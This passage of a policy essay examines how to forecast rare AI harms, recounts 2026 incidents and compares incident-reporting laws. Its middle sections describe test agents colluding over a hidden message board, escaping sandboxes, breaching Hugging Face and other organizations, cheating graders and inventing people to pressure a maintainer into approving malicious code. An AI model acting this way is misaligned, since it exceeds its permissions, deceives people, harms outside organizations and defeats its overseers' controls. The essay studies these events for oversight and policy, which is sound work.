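The average error in the main test was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold, which is much larger than those percentages suggest. If 72% of the same forecasts were within a factor of ten, the other 28% must have been wrong by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, or about 3,000-fold. Most forecasts were therefore useful, but a developer would not know in advance which ones to distrust. To save computing time, most of the tests also measured only the chance of one particular harmful sentence, although a model can give the same instructions in many other words.

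Jones and colleagues also applied the method to loss of control, using multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. The forecasts were off by only about 5 percentage points on average. But Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that a model's answers about a described situation are poor evidence of how it would act with real tools and messy information. If they are right, a method that forecasts the answers accurately may still fail to predict what the model would do. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the answers might not match the model's behaviour in more open-ended tasks.

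### When the sample lacks the dangerous case

The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues state this assumption and note that attackers may adapt their queries to the model and that users may find new uses for it. Angell and colleagues found that even rewording a query, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

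Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecasts on prompts from real users that a dataset had marked as toxic, measuring the chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, the forecast was about 60 times too low. Jones and colleagues generated all the queries for a given substance from the same instructions, so their samples were probably more uniform than real users' queries.

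Schwarzer and Niekum identify two ways the forecast can fail. The highest scores may not continue along the straight line, or real use may include a rare kind of query that the test lacks. They studied the second problem in an experiment where a model had to keep a password secret and 0.32% of the prompts were especially effective attacks. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 prompts contained about three on average. No forecast based only on common prompts can succeed if the model's responses to them carry little information about its responses to rare ones.

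That is close to step 4 of Yudkowsky's argument, in a form that researchers can test. A real opportunity to take over would be a rare kind of input that tests don't include, so no number of additional ordinary test queries would fix the forecast.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that its rare failures are easier to predict from its common behaviour. In their two main experiments, this cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 and also lowered the worst risks. They warn that a model might learn to score well without becoming safer, for instance by revealing the password later in its reply. They checked longer replies for this and found no leaks after training, though their models were small and the training included the same kinds of attacks.

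OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes an attempt to make the test resemble real use from the start, by running a new model on realistic conversations before release. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the researchers used about 1.3 million conversations and four models. For GPT-5.4, they finalized their predictions before looking at any data from real use, a stricter check than Jones and colleagues could make.

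According to the news site AlgeriaTech, the estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.5, with some errors near tenfold, and the method can't reliably detect behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. In a service that handles a billion messages a day, behaviour slightly rarer than that could still occur almost 5,000 times daily. The method is therefore good for finding common faults but much less useful for the rare ones that could matter most. Models also seldom have a chance to do anything catastrophic in ordinary conversations.

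In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rarer behaviour by multiplying conditional probabilities, as reactor analysts do. They find, say, the most extreme tenth of responses, then search among similar prompts for the most extreme tenth of those. Four such steps get to behaviour with a probability of 1 in 10,000. They used the method to study excessively long and repetitive answers, and some estimates took as few as 200 evaluations. Because an artificial procedure generates the prompts, they caution that the results are for comparing models and do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

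For misuse, even a perfect forecast of how often an AI model will give harmful answers would provide only the rate of one precursor. Someone who obtains instructions for making a pathogen still has to get the materials, do the laboratory work and release the result. Reactor analysts could estimate the chances of the later steps in an accident from thousands of pump and valve tests. Nobody has comparable records of people trying to make pathogens, so the chance that a harmful answer leads to a pandemic remains a matter of judgment.

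## What did the AI incidents of 2026 show?

Between July and October 2026, four AI developers disclosed roughly 30 cases in which their own agents had taken unauthorized actions during training or testing, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* Agents are AI models that use software tools to work through a task over many steps without waiting for instructions. None is known to have injured anyone, but some broke into real organizations or tried to deceive real people, and in at least one case an alert person prevented worse damage. These cases are the best test so far of whether AI has precursors that regulators can use.

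### The attack on Hugging Face

In the most serious case, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that stores AI models and datasets for other developers. On 8 July, OpenAI started cybersecurity tests with tens of thousands of agents, which it intended to keep apart from one another and off the internet. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent had to break into a piece of software and bring back a hidden code as proof. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that agents stuck on their tasks found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. On 11 July, they broke into Hugging Face's servers and took a limited amount of private data and some of the company's credentials.

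OpenAI let three outside researchers study the agents' behaviour at its offices for a total of six days. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

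The agents had already worked out how to produce the hidden codes by cheating. They believed that the automatic grader would also check how they had got the codes, and they hoped to find clues about the grader at Hugging Face. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, and the attack did not raise their scores.

The attack had precursors. On 12 May, two months earlier, an agent in a training run left a note asking other agents for a missing file. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. Security staff rebuilt it and testing resumed, but the people leading the response didn't know about the agents' message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act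 on them. Babcock & Wilcox similarly failed to act on warning signs before the Three Mile Island accident, although its engineers understood what they had seen and OpenAI's staff may not have.

OpenAI discovered the intrusion late. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it, while the agents were still active on OpenAI's own network. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate, and the next day it traced the attack to its own agents.

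### Breaches that took months to surface

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic audited 141,006 evaluations of its Claude models and found that Claude had gained unauthorized access to the networks of three organizations, according to Defense One's *Anthropic confirms its AI breached 3 organizations during testing* (2026). The tests should have kept Claude away from real systems, but a misunderstanding with Anthropic's testing partner left the machines connected to the internet. The testers had told the models they were in an offline simulation. A malicious software package from one test ended up on 15 outside systems, including a security company's.

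Anthropic disclosed more cases in October. A model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form found the real one online and submitted it instead. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August, and the State Department processed none of them, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). Another model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip on 18 July, and Anthropic didn't notice for 72 days.

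OpenAI's agents also breached the Medicare portal of Services Australia, the agency that pays the country's public health benefits. OpenAI told the Australian government 84 days later. Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had carried out a breach in May. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the May hijacking of a German website, which OpenAI had not disclosed.

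Delays like these make it hard to judge a trend from disclosures. As a made-up example, suppose ten incidents happen every month and each takes 80 days to become public. At any moment, outsiders won't know about roughly 27 incidents that have already happened, and the latest two months will always look unusually safe.

### Frequencies from tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, has published numbers that come much closer to a real frequency. In July it ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in ten of those runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence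 of real-world harm.

Seventeen of the 19 actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the other two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. That leaves nine runs for Mythos 5, and the rates for the models look very different:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10–36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.1–15% |
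| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8% | 4–15% |

The true uncertainty is larger than the table suggests, because the intervals assume independent runs and these runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and it also left accounts and files that later agents found and used. AISI says that most of the actions belonged to a single line of activity by one agent.

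The rates also apply only to unusual conditions. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge by legitimate means. The mistake doesn't explain all the misbehaviour, because agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

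Anthropic's audit found three breaches in 141,006 evaluations, or about one in 47,000, with a 95% interval from one in 16,000 to one in 230,000. AISI's rate of one run in 12 is nearly 4,000 times higher. Much of the gap probably comes from what each organization counted. Anthropic counted successful breaches over a broad set of evaluations, many of which may have offered no route to an outside system. AISI counted attempts in one difficult challenge with open internet access. Both rates could be correct for their own purposes, but a regulator can't use them to tell how often agents misbehave in ordinary use.

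### What counts as exposure?

Reactor-years are easy to count, but AI agents have no agreed unit of exposure, and the choice of unit can greatly change the estimated rate of harm.

It is more accurate to count the attack on Hugging Face as one attack in one round of testing than as 700 attackers among tens of thousands of agents, which would be a rate of a few percent at most. The agents influenced each other, and more than 90% of the 533 agents that were active on the message board during the attack soon joined it. Because this was a common-cause failure, the 700 agents provide little more information about how often such attacks start than a single agent would.

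Developers could count their own tests, but AI use outside their offices is difficult to count. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) notes that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools by early 2026, and that half of the downloaded agents could operate in unconstrained environments. Many models are also free to download, and no company keeps a central count of how often people run them on their own machines. In June, researchers at the University of Toronto used such models to power a worm, a program that spreads itself between computers, and showed that it could change its strategy as it spread. If someone released such a worm, no one could calculate the rate of harm per run.

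### Databases and the duty to report

Until 2026, most public records of AI incidents were voluntary collections. The AI Incident Database, established by the Partnership on AI, has more than 2,000 reports of harm, but it covers tangible harms from systems already in use, so it would not normally include a near miss in a company's test. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses a broader definition that includes events that could have caused harm but did not, though it notes that there was no agreed definition as of July 2025.

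The count depends heavily on the definition and sources used. The TechRadar article gives a figure of roughly 30 disclosed accounts, but its own tally of company reports and documented cases is over 80. Its author co-founded Mitiga, a security company that sells protection against this kind of intrusion, so he has an interest in a high count, but he may well be right. If two counts for the same few months differ by a factor of almost three, a regulator can't use either to tell whether things are getting better.

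California had required incident reporting since January, which should have produced a better record. Under SB 53, the narrower bill that Wiener wrote after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, developers of the most powerful models have to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. But the law covers only a limited set of events outside evaluations, including injuries, deaths and dangerously deceptive behaviour by a model. At a hearing in August, a state official said the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local (2026).

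Lawmakers partly chose this gap. They weakened a provision on hacking so that companies would have to report hacking only when it caused physical harm, as San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line* explains. An analysis for the California State Assembly lists other cuts made in response to the bill's opponents, including independent audits that would have started in 2030. A rule that requires reports only after physical harm would be of little use for studying precursors. A similar rule for reactors would probably have excluded even Three Mile Island, where the core melted but no one was directly injured.

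New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. Both states require a report within 24 hours if lives are in danger. The New York law covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the definition in Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), developers must report loss of control of a model only if it causes death or bodily injury. An earlier version of the bill would have covered events that only had the potential for serious harm. If the final act had been in force in July, its loss-of-control clause would not have applied to the attack on Hugging Face.

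The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and OpenAI notified the European authorities. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the research organization GovAI, points out that the EU doesn't require an independent investigation or make developers share what they learn with the rest of the industry. GovAI wants both the EU and the American states to extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use.

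The broadest definition of an incident is in voluntary guidance. On 16 October, three US agencies published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which the standards agency NIST co-wrote. "Super intelligence" is the US administration's term for advanced AI. The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is affected. It also defines a near miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

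| Rule | Deadline | Treatment of events without injury |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Mostly outside the duty to report |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Loss of control counts only with death or injury |
| EU AI Act | Without undue delay | Some serious incidents count, near misses don't |
| US federal practices | None that binds | Control incidents and near misses both count |

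The federal definition would include the visa applications and the message board that OpenAI's team noticed in May. It leaves out cases where an attacker tricks an agent into misbehaving. That is sensible for studying loss of control, but a regulator interested in cyberattacks would need to count those cases too.

Even with good definitions, honest reporting depends partly on inspections and penalties, as it did for reactors. Fines under the RAISE Act can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the first fine is at most 0.2% of that revenue. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

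Outsiders provide some check on company reporting. Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible, and New York will let the public report suspected incidents. Companies that report candidly take a legal risk, because a plaintiff or prosecutor can use a report to show what a company knew and when. GovAI proposes piloting protections for companies that report early. New York has exempted its incident reports from public records law, which may make companies more candid but makes it harder for outside researchers to learn from the reports.

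### What would have had to go wrong next?

The AI incidents have no event tree like those for reactors, although one can start to draw the first branches.

In AISI's test, the agent had already written and submitted malicious code, so an analyst would set the probability of those steps to 1. The next step depended on the maintainer, and researchers could estimate how often maintainers approve malicious code from strangers, perhaps by running controlled trials with their consent. The analyst would then need to know how many people would install the code, what the agent would do with the access, and whether anyone would stop it. There is no past record of any of these later steps, and the last two could change with every new model.

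A calculation with invented numbers shows how much these gaps matter. Suppose each of the 30 disclosed cases was three steps away from a catastrophe. If each step had a 1 in 10 chance of happening, each case would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in catastrophe, and the expected total would be 0.03 catastrophes. If each step had a 1 in 100 chance, the expected total would be 0.00003. A government might reasonably halt the tests in the first situation and accept them in the second, but the incident reports contain no evidence that either estimate is more accurate.

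METR has asked investigators to establish whether the agents would have been willing to do something more severe under other circumstances, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Developers could partly answer this by replaying an incident with opportunities to do greater harm, provided the model doesn't detect that it is a test. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

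### Models that change faster than the record

By the time investigators finish, the model they are studying may be out of use. OpenAI quarantined the internal research model that had led the attack on Hugging Face, which was a sensible precaution but means that the best-documented case of 2026 concerns a model nobody now uses. Rates of misbehavior can change even during one model's training. OpenAI found that unauthorized communication between agents became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the model.

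AISI's experience shows how an old record can mislead. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it says it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced. The earlier clean runs were evidence, but only about the earlier models. In July, Mythos 5 misbehaved in a fifth of its runs, while the other five models in AISI's test, apart from GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in none.

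Findings about causes may stay valid longer than findings about rates. Three investigations of two separate incidents point to difficult or impossible tasks as a trigger. Before the ExploitGym incident, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had never been solved by an OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Wijk and colleagues also found that the agents who looked for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks, and AISI attributed part of what it saw to difficult or misconfigured tasks.

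Developers can act on that without estimating the rate of catastrophe. They can check that a task has a solution and teach agents to give up when it has none. Minogue thought the NRC's precursors were most useful for finding dangerous kinds of event, and the incidents of 2026 have already been useful in that way.

### How much do the incidents reveal about catastrophe?

Some people close to the events found them less alarming than the headlines suggested. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. Anthropic blamed its own cases mainly on faulty test software and operational mistakes. One reader of an essay on the incident suggested that the system was trying very hard to finish its task and found that communicating and hiding information helped.

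The agents were trying to get a passing grade, and Wijk and colleagues found that they rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. Nobody has shown that any of the agents was waiting for a chance to take over. When OpenAI noticed the intrusion and began stopping the test runs, the agents didn't prevent it. The incidents are therefore weak evidence for the most extreme fears about loss of control.

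But an agent could cause a catastrophe without malice. Wijk and colleagues report that agents recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task, and took part anyway because they thought it would help the group. An agent that reasons like this about a power company's network could do great damage while trying to pass a test. The test conditions don't fully excuse the agents' behavior, because companies will want agents that can work for long periods on hard problems with internet access.

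Sam Marks expected clumsy failures to come before skilled ones, and for OpenAI they did. Agents left notes for each other for two months before they attacked another company, and they described their plans in reasoning that investigators could read. That is encouraging for anyone who hopes to catch later systems early, but it is weaker evidence about systems that are better at concealment. Yudkowsky's argument about the first critical try was about such systems. One of the three investigators, giving a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and said it might be the last.

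How much the incidents should change a person's mind depends on what they believed beforehand, as with the two Bayesian observers after a single catastrophe. People who already expected agents to break rules under pressure have learned mostly details, while people who thought an unprompted attack by AI agents on an outside company was science fiction have much more to revise. Neither group has learned much about the chance of mass deaths.

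### Did the warnings change anything?

OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" for itself and the world. It delayed its large training runs, restricted internet access in its tests, and put more computing power into monitoring what agents write while they reason. The office of US Representative Casar, a Texas Democrat, asked Anthropic in a letter whether it would also delay comparable training until METR had reviewed its incidents. AISI introduced monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test, and began auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour.

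These responses came within weeks and before anyone died, which is how learning from precursors is supposed to work. They were also mostly voluntary. OpenAI decided what the outside investigators could examine, and it excluded how well its safeguards worked and how well it responded. It could also remove non-public information from their report, although the investigators said they had noted any important redactions. Although an investigation on those terms can explain what the agents did, it can't establish whether the company was negligent.

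The US government has responded similarly. In October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately. It then put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the reporting process. The three agencies published their voluntary practices the next day. Federal officials have thus started to collect the evidence that Casper and colleagues wanted process rules to produce, but no statute requires companies to supply it.

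The incidents reopened the argument over SB 1047 in California. Wiener told Mission Local that the vetoed bill would have covered the attack on Hugging Face and that events had proved its critics wrong. He has a fair case against critics who dismissed autonomous attacks as science fiction. But the bill was about catastrophes, and there has not been one. OpenAI and AISI were also running the kind of tests the bill would have encouraged when their agents got out of control. A law that requires companies to test for dangerous capabilities also needs to make them test safely.

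Lofgren and her colleague Ro Khanna said they didn't regret opposing the bill. Khanna argued that regulation should be federal, and the United States still has no comprehensive federal law on AI. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, now wants California to strengthen SB 53.

Newsom's office at first defended the existing law, SB 53, saying it was designed to be updated as threats evolved. On 18 November California published recommendations for new legislation, including safety and security standards, ongoing oversight of developers and emergency powers (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). These are still proposals, but they go well beyond reporting harm after it happens.

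## What can rules rest on when there are no frequencies?

If a lack of recorded harm never counts against a rule, the argument for acting before harm occurs is too broad. Imagining a disaster would be enough to justify almost any rule against almost any new technology. In the 1990s, for example, Congress could have required licences for search engines in case a terrorist used one to plan an attack.

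The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made a version of this objection in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He argued that trial and error also produces safety, because people discover hazards by using things and a richer society can afford better hospitals and stronger buildings. A government that allows nothing until someone has proved it harmless gives up those gains. Wildavsky preferred to meet unpredictable dangers with resilience, the ability to recover from whatever goes wrong.

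The legal scholar Cass Sunstein criticized the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). In its strong form, the principle requires developers to rule out harm. Sunstein pointed out that precautions also carry risks, so a government that applied the principle consistently could neither allow a technology nor ban it. After Fukushima, for example, Germany closed reactors early and burned more coal. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year.

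In a 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that estimates of the risk of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. A forecaster can count similar past events or calculate from a tested theory, as astronomers do for asteroids. They found no similar events or tested theory for AI extinction, which leaves only personal judgment expressed as a percentage. Casper and colleagues report that Narayanan and Kapoor also argued against the precautionary principle and thought policymakers should stay noncommittal while the uncertainty lasts.

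### Which dangers justify a rule?

Wildavsky's argument for trial and error works for errors that people can survive and correct, but not for an error that makes further trials impossible. He was still right that delaying a useful technology harms people, even if nobody can identify them.

Sunstein accepts a narrower kind of precaution. He thinks that when officials can't assign probabilities to catastrophic outcomes, they may reasonably guard against the worst one, provided they consider the cost of the precaution and the dangers it creates.

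The law professor Matthew Tokson (2024) answered Narayanan and Kapoor in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*. They start from the principle that a state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Tokson replied that this would invalidate a large share of existing law. He also denied that AI extinction lacks precedents. An AI system would have to become more capable than people, have goals that were not aligned with theirs, and displace them until they died out. He thinks each step has relevant precedents, such as programs that beat people at chess, chatbots that threatened their users, and invasive species that wiped out native animals. A forecaster can estimate the probability of each step and multiply the estimates to get the probability of extinction.

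Reactor analysts also multiply the probabilities of each step, but they had data from thousands of pump tests. Tokson lists invasive species that caused extinctions without counting those that caused none, so his examples do not give a rate. Probabilities of 80%, 50% and 50% for the three steps give a 20% chance of extinction, while 30%, 5% and 2% give 0.03%, nearly 700 times lower. It is hard to rule out either estimate using the history he cites. Tokson has shown that estimates of this kind can have some basis, but Narayanan and Kapoor are right that they are very unreliable.

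Together, the replies suggest four questions about a feared catastrophe: whether anyone has described how it would happen, whether anyone has measured a capability it requires, whether society could recover, and what society would lose by adopting the proposed rule if the danger turned out not to be real. Toasters fail the first question because nobody can describe how one would cause a catastrophe. The early fears about GPT-2 had a mechanism, the mass production of propaganda, but society could have recovered from most of that harm, and nobody had shown that the model could cause much of it.

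Rules on AI help with pathogens are easier to justify. The steps are well known, testers can measure how much a model helps with some of them, and nobody can recall a virus once it has spread. Measurement can also weaken the case for a rule. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise in which teams playing terrorists planned a biological attack, and access to a language model made little difference to their plans. That was a good reason to worry less about the models of the time, but it is weak evidence about later ones.

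For loss of control, the mechanism is disputed and the measurements are partial. The incidents of 2026 showed that agents will break out of their test environments and attack an outside company, but not that they would try to take power from people. This evidence seems enough to justify requiring secure test environments, but it is weaker support for a ban on further development, which would do far more harm if the fear proved wrong.

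This filter relies mostly on measured capability, because people can invent a plausible mechanism for nearly any harm. The burden a rule imposes also matters a great deal. LawAI, a legal research organization, recommends a strategy it calls "radical optionality", which concentrates on policies that add meaningfully to safety without significantly slowing innovation. Few critics of precaution would object to such policies, though they may disagree about which ones qualify.

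### Planning for the worst case

The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the odds, from uncertainty, where they can list the possible outcomes but can't say how likely each one is. Under uncertainty, a policymaker can use a decision rule called maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Tokson recommends maximin for technologies that create a nontrivial risk of catastrophe, and he considers AI a prime example.

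Here is an invented case, with gains and losses in billions of dollars:

| Policy | AI is harmless | AI is dangerous | AI would have stopped a pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 100 | −10,000 | 100 |
| Safety tests | 90 | −1,000 | −100 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 | −3,000 |

If the policymaker considers only the first two possibilities, maximin requires choosing the ban, because the ban's worst outcome is zero. A ban is far stricter than SB 1047, which Tokson called a small step in the right direction. Maximin would also require banning toasters if someone put an imagined toaster catastrophe in the second column.

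The pandemic column illustrates Sunstein's objection. With it included, the worst outcome is a loss of 3,000 under a ban and 1,000 under testing, so maximin favors testing. The answer changed because someone thought of another disaster, without any new evidence about AI. Maximin avoids estimating probabilities, but its result depends completely on which disasters are listed. Tokson excludes toasters by requiring a "nontrivial" risk, which is sensible but requires a rough estimate of probability.

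A rough probability may be enough to justify a rule that loses little if the danger is not real. In the first two columns, tests lose 10 compared with no rule if AI is harmless and save 9,000 if it is dangerous. If p is the chance that AI is dangerous, tests are better on average than no rule when p is above 0.11%, and better than a ban when p is below 8.3%. Anyone whose estimate falls between 1 in 900 and 1 in 12, a range spanning a factor of about 75, should therefore choose the tests.

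This partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor. An estimate that is much too unreliable for setting an insurance premium can still be good enough for choosing a cheap rule. A more expensive rule needs a better estimate. If the tests cost 50 instead of 10, they are worth having only when p is above 0.55%, and a ban requires confidence that the danger is even greater.

Both methods need a list of outcomes. The *Dark Speculation* paper argues that for AI the problem is more basic than Knight's uncertainty, because nobody has yet thought of many of the possible harms. It proposes imagining them systematically, as the US government already does for terrorism.

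### Pricing disasters that have never happened

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress created a programme in which the federal government shares the cost of extreme terrorist attacks with private insurers. Since 2016 the Treasury has also used the programme to collect estimates through an annual data call. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) explains how the data call works and proposes a version for AI.

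Each year, Treasury officials write a detailed scenario of an attack that has never happened. Insurers work out which of their customers the attack would affect, then estimate how much the insurers and the government would each pay, including for property damage, lost business and injured workers. A contractor combines the answers and removes the companies' names. All but the smallest insurers have had to take part since 2017, and at least 90% of the relevant companies respond.

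In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane loaded with fuel into data centres in Virginia, while others attack a large cloud-computing provider with malicious software. Officials specified the coordinates of the crash and told insurers to assume that the cloud service would return within a week. Recamara (2026) reports in *TRIA has never paid a claim* that the Treasury modelled insured customers' losses from an attack of this kind at about $14.6 billion, of which the government would pay about $4.85 billion. Computer-related losses made up 88% of the total, although Congress designed the programme before such coverage existed. Recamara adds that nobody has settled how officials would identify the attackers and certify the attack, or what the policies would cover. The exercise is valuable largely because a government can fix such gaps before an attack.

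But insurers answering the data call estimate only how much a disaster would cost, and a regulator also needs to know how likely it is. If an attack with losses of $14.6 billion has a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year, the expected loss is $146 million a year. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is $1.46 million a year, and the insurers' answers are compatible with either chance.

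Experience has not tested the answers either. The terrorism programme has paid no claims in almost 24 years, but by the rule of three this excludes only rates above about one in eight per year. Carpenter and his co-authors point out that people considered terrorism uninsurable in 2001 and that a thriving industry now covers it. But the government backs that industry, which has never had to pay for an attack of the size the programme exists to cover.

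Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that an AI catastrophe could be global and set off others, so an AI version of the terrorism programme might have to become much larger than the original. But they argue that some estimates would carry over, since a pathogen does the same damage whether or not an AI system helped to design it. The terrorism programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year, so even a modest improvement in planning could justify an AI version.

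People who price a scenario may have a stake in the answer. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) reports an AI insurance company's estimate that an AI catastrophe could do around $100 billion of direct damage. Some people in the industry called the company's warnings overblown. In weather insurance, the incentive can be to underestimate losses. One modeller quoted in The Decoder's *Insurers turn to generative AI for catastrophe modeling* said that insurers generally buy the model with the lower loss estimate because it lets them sell more policies. Requiring several hundred insurers to participate probably reduces this problem, but it won't remove a bias that most of them share.

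### Adding odds to the stories

The *Dark Speculation* framework provides a way to estimate the missing probabilities. One body writes the scenarios, and a separate group of underwriters estimates how often each would happen and how much it would cost. The first body then combines the estimates, publishes the result and writes another scenario. Each round produces estimates for a possible disaster that nobody had imagined before.

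If underwriters expect a scenario once in 200 years and put its cost at $100 billion, it adds $0.5 billion a year to the expected loss. Now consider an analyst who does no organized imagining and has only a 20% chance of thinking of this scenario anyway. On average that analyst will count 0.2 × $0.5 billion, or $0.1 billion, and leave out the other $0.4 billion. In general, the analyst's estimate is too low by

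(1 − π) × λ × ξ

where π is the chance of thinking of the scenario anyway, λ is its yearly frequency and ξ is its average cost.

The formula measures the analyst's error against the underwriters' estimate, as if that estimate were correct, so it is almost bound to favour organized speculation. Carpenter and colleagues admit that there is no way to check the estimates against reality without a real catastrophe. They allow for errors in the estimated losses but assume that these average out to zero. If the underwriters all trained on the same models and share a mistake, averaging their answers will preserve it.

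Separating the writers from the underwriters gives some protection against runaway imagination, because a sceptical underwriter can give a writer's lurid disaster a probability close to zero. This works only if the underwriters stay sceptical, and vivid detail makes that harder. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published an experiment with professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would then break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability, although a break preceded by an invasion can't be more likely than a break for any reason.

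Carpenter and his co-authors want detailed scenarios because each detail shows where someone could intervene. In their example, a terrorist uses an AI model to design a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway. They suggest watching for relevant queries to the model and for attempts to use laboratories that could make the agent. A security agency can act on these suggestions even if the estimated probability is badly wrong, much as the NRC could use its list of precursors without trusting its estimate of the melt rate.

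### Asking experts

The probabilities have to come from people's judgment, and researchers have developed methods for collecting it. In a Delphi study, experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and revise their own over several rounds. This lets them learn from one another without a senior or talkative member dominating the discussion.

*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a RAND study in which 24 American experts answered three rounds of questions in January and February 2025. The experts rated 11 kinds of policy for reducing the probability of an AI catastrophe, but did not estimate the probability itself. They gave the highest ratings to voluntary safety standards and incentives for finding and disclosing risks, and the lowest to mandatory audits, mandatory standards and government restrictions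 on who may do what.

The experts' low rating for audits doesn't show that audits are ineffective. They were judging feasibility as well as desirability, and they thought comprehensive federal measures unlikely within five to ten years, so the rating may partly be a forecast about Congress. They also gave the rating more than a year before the incidents of 2026, which may have changed some minds.

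Survey estimates of the probability of catastrophe are unstable. Tokson relies on a survey that Katja Grace and her colleagues published in 2024. He says a majority of AI experts in it put the chance of extinction or something equally bad at 10% or more, but the share was between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording of the question. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute had AI specialists debate the risk for months with superforecasters, people with a strong record on short-range predictions. The median specialist put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, and the debate hardly narrowed the gap.

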